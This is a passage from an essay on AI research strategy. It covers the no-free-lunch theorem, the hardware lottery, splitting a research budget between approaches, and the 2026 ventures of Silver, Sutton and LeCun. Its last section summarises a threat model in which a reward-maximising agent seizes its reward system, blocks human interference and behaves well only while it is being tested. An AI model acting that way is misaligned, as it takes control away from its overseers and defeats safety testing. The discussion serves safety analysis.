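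The essay also doesn't settle which learning method will win. Predicting text is a general method that uses computation well, and so is random search over a network's weights. Sutton and his opponents disagree about whether a language model counts as a general learner or as a store of human knowledge, so neither side can use the lesson to prove its case.

### No free lunch

People sometimes use mathematics to argue for a stronger conclusion, that no method can be best. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every search method does equally well on average over all possible problems of a certain kind, a result known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

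An example with three closed boxes shows why. Each box is either empty or contains a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Someone who opens the left box and then the middle one finds a coin in the first box in four arrangements, and in at least one of the two boxes in six. Any other order gives the same numbers. So does a plan that chooses the next box based on what the last one contained, because an unopened box contains a coin in exactly half of the remaining possible arrangements.

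Now suppose there are always two coins, in neighbouring boxes. Only two arrangements remain, and both have a coin in the middle box. Opening that box first always finds a coin, while opening the left one first finds a coin half the time. The methods were equal before only because we had averaged over worlds without any pattern.

In such an average, a learner that uses its experience does no better than one that ignores it. If the theorem described our world, it would be an argument against all learning, not just reinforcement learning. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence avoids this result by giving simple environments more weight, and under their weights one agent, AIXI, gets the highest score. So the theorem doesn't show that reinforcement learning must have an equally good rival. It is still a reminder that every method relies on assumptions. For example, a neural network that estimates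 values works well only if situations it treats as similar tend to lead to similar returns.

### Ideas that fit the machines

A method can also win because it suits the computers of its time. Sara Hooker called this "The Hardware Lottery" in a 2020 essay. Her main example is neural networks, whose basic training method was known decades before it became practical. Graphics chips, developed for video games, turned out to be very good at the arithmetic it requires. She cites a 2012 project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to recognise cats, among other things. A year later, another team did the same task with two such cores and four graphics chips.

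Today's methods may owe some of their lead to the same kind of luck. Sutton told 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that present computers waste energy moving data between memory and processor, and that leaving the data in place would be far more efficient. A learning method that needed such a machine would look hopeless on today's computers. Even researchers who reject language models depend on the hardware that made those models successful. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that Silver's new company will use Nvidia's latest graphics chips.

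An engineer might answer that fitting the available machines is an advantage, because human-level AI will have to run on machines somebody can buy. This is a good reason to use the leading method now, but Hooker's point is that we can't conclude a rival method could never succeed just because it hasn't succeeded yet.

Past effort can distort a comparison in the same way. On a simulated hopping task, Li and colleagues' version of PPO first scored 1,920, and their version of SAC scored 2,475. After a search had improved both, PPO scored 3,526 and SAC scored 2,781. These are averages of three runs each, and SAC's runs varied a lot, so the order could change again. But anyone who had dropped PPO because of the first two scores might have dropped the better method.

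### Splitting a budget

Suppose someone has a fixed budget for building a human-level AI. The leading approach has a 70% chance of success with the whole budget and a 68% chance with nine tenths of it. A rival approach has a 10% chance with the remaining tenth. Is the rival worth funding?

If the two methods succeed or fail independently, both fail with probability 0.32 × 0.90 = 0.288, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.712, which is better than 0.70. But if the rival can succeed only when the leader does, perhaps because both depend on the same unproven idea, the chance is 0.68 and the money for the rival is wasted.

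The rival is useful only in the cases where the leader fails. It must succeed in at least 6.25% of those cases to make up for the leader's loss of 0.02. In the best case, the rival would work only where the leader failed, raising the total to 0.78.

PPO, GRPO and DiscoRL all need somebody to provide good rewards. If human-level AI turns out to be hard because nobody can score open-ended work, all three will probably fail, so funding all of them gives little protection. A system that plans with a learned world model, as V-JEPA 2 does, would be a better hedge against that problem, even if its overall chance of success is lower.

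In the same example, it would be better to spend everything on the leader if losing a tenth of the budget lowered its chance of success to 0.60, because splitting the budget with an independent rival would then give a combined chance of only 0.64. A small cut does this much harm when an approach works only above a certain size. A frontier training run may be like this, since a model trained with nine tenths of the chips might lose to a competitor's.

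There are good reasons to commit now. The publication Transformer notes that scaling still works, with little hard evidence that it will soon stop. Researchers who concentrate on one approach also find and fix its problems faster, and many methods look poor until someone has fixed their problems.

Researchers can stay open to other methods at first and commit later, as the AlphaGo team did. The project began as a small investigation by Silver, Aja Huang and an intern, Chris Maddison. The team had a bet on whether their search-free network could beat a strong amateur. When it did, Silver and Hassabis added people and set out to beat the world's best players. The small investigation helped them decide where to commit more resources, a benefit that the calculation above leaves out.

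A single company also doesn't have to pursue every approach. If ten companies each commit to a different one, the field stays open and each company still gets the benefits of focus. Silver's modesty therefore makes most sense as advice to the field. The risk is that every company does the same calculation and picks the 0.70 option, which would leave the field with only one approach.

### The bets of 2026

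Several well-known researchers have recently chosen other approaches. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that it is time to go back to research, "just with big computers". Others have more specific plans.

Silver's Ineffable Intelligence has the purest reinforcement learning plan. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes a system that learns everything from its own experience: "No pre-training. No imitation." Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) names AlphaZero as the main model for the project. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* quotes Silver comparing human data to a fossil fuel that offered an amazing shortcut, and self-learning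 systems to renewable energy. In April 2026 the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn calls Europe's largest seed investment. It has since hired Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on DiscoRL, to run reinforcement learning.

Sutton left Keen Technologies in July to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. He and Javed want their continual learner to have a trillion parameters and run on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Sutton told 金 that babies move on to another toy once they stop learning from the first, and that he would like agents to measure their own learning progress and treat it as a reward. So he is open to large changes in the methods, as long as the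 agent still learns from its own experience.

Before leaving Meta in 2025, LeCun said that scaling language models would not lead to human-level AI. He founded AMI Labs, which aims to build world models that predict the effects of actions in an abstract form, and eventually to use them for office work as well as for moving objects. With such a model, a system could break a goal, such as launching a product in a new market, into smaller steps and check each one in the model.

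Two of these three companies want to use more reinforcement learning than the leading companies do. Both reject human data, and both would fail if learning from scratch in a rich world proved too slow. Only LeCun's company, AMI Labs, wants to reduce the role of rewards. If Ineffable succeeded, that would show that a system can do without pretraining, but not whether it needed reinforcement learning. If AMI Labs built a human-level system that learned almost entirely by observation and prediction, that would be strong evidence that reward learning is at most a small part of what is necessary.

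The money shows that investors take these ideas seriously, but it isn't evidence that the ideas work. Many researchers at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI still believe language models can go a long way, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

### Safety as a reason for alternatives

Some researchers want an alternative to reinforcement learning even if it works well. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Michael Cohen and colleagues (2024) worry about very capable agents that plan far ahead to maximise reward. Suppose an agent receives an average reward of 0.8 a day for doing what people want, but could receive 1 a day forever by taking control of the system that delivers its rewards. If the attempt has a 90% chance of success and failure brings no reward, trying is worth an average of 0.9 a day, which is better than 0.8. The agent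 would also have a reason to stop people from interfering afterwards. Tests may not reveal the danger, because a capable agent could behave well while it was being tested. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow anyone to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI" instead of agents. One part would develop theories to explain what it observes, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities attached. The system would have no goals of its own in the world. It could help with research and check actions proposed by other systems. If it gave an action a 3% chance of causing serious harm and the limit were 1%, the action would not go ahead.

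In Silver's terms, the incentive in Cohen's argument comes from the problem rather than the method. Any agent that maximises reward over a long time would have it, including AIXI or a planner with an excellent world model and the same reward. Replacing policy gradients with evolution strategies would therefore not make such an agent safe. Bengio and colleagues avoid the danger by giving up the long-term goal, so their system would not be designed to solve the reinforcement learning problem. It might match people at explaining and predicting, but someone else would have to do work that requires pursuing a long-term goal, such as running a laboratory.

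This is also why it may struggle to compete. Customers pay for systems that finish a job, and a company could turn a system that answers questions well into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then taking that action. The danger of one method is not evidence that a safer one will be as capable. The 2025 paper is a research plan and does not describe a working system that rivals the leading models.

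Safety can still change the budget decision. Even a rival method that succeeds only when the leading one does would give people a choice between two working systems, and that could be worth the loss of 0.02. Laws could matter more than funding. If governments banned the most capable reward-maximising agents, as Cohen and colleagues recommend, a Scientist AI would not have to compete with them, but the ban would have to hold in every country able to build such agents.
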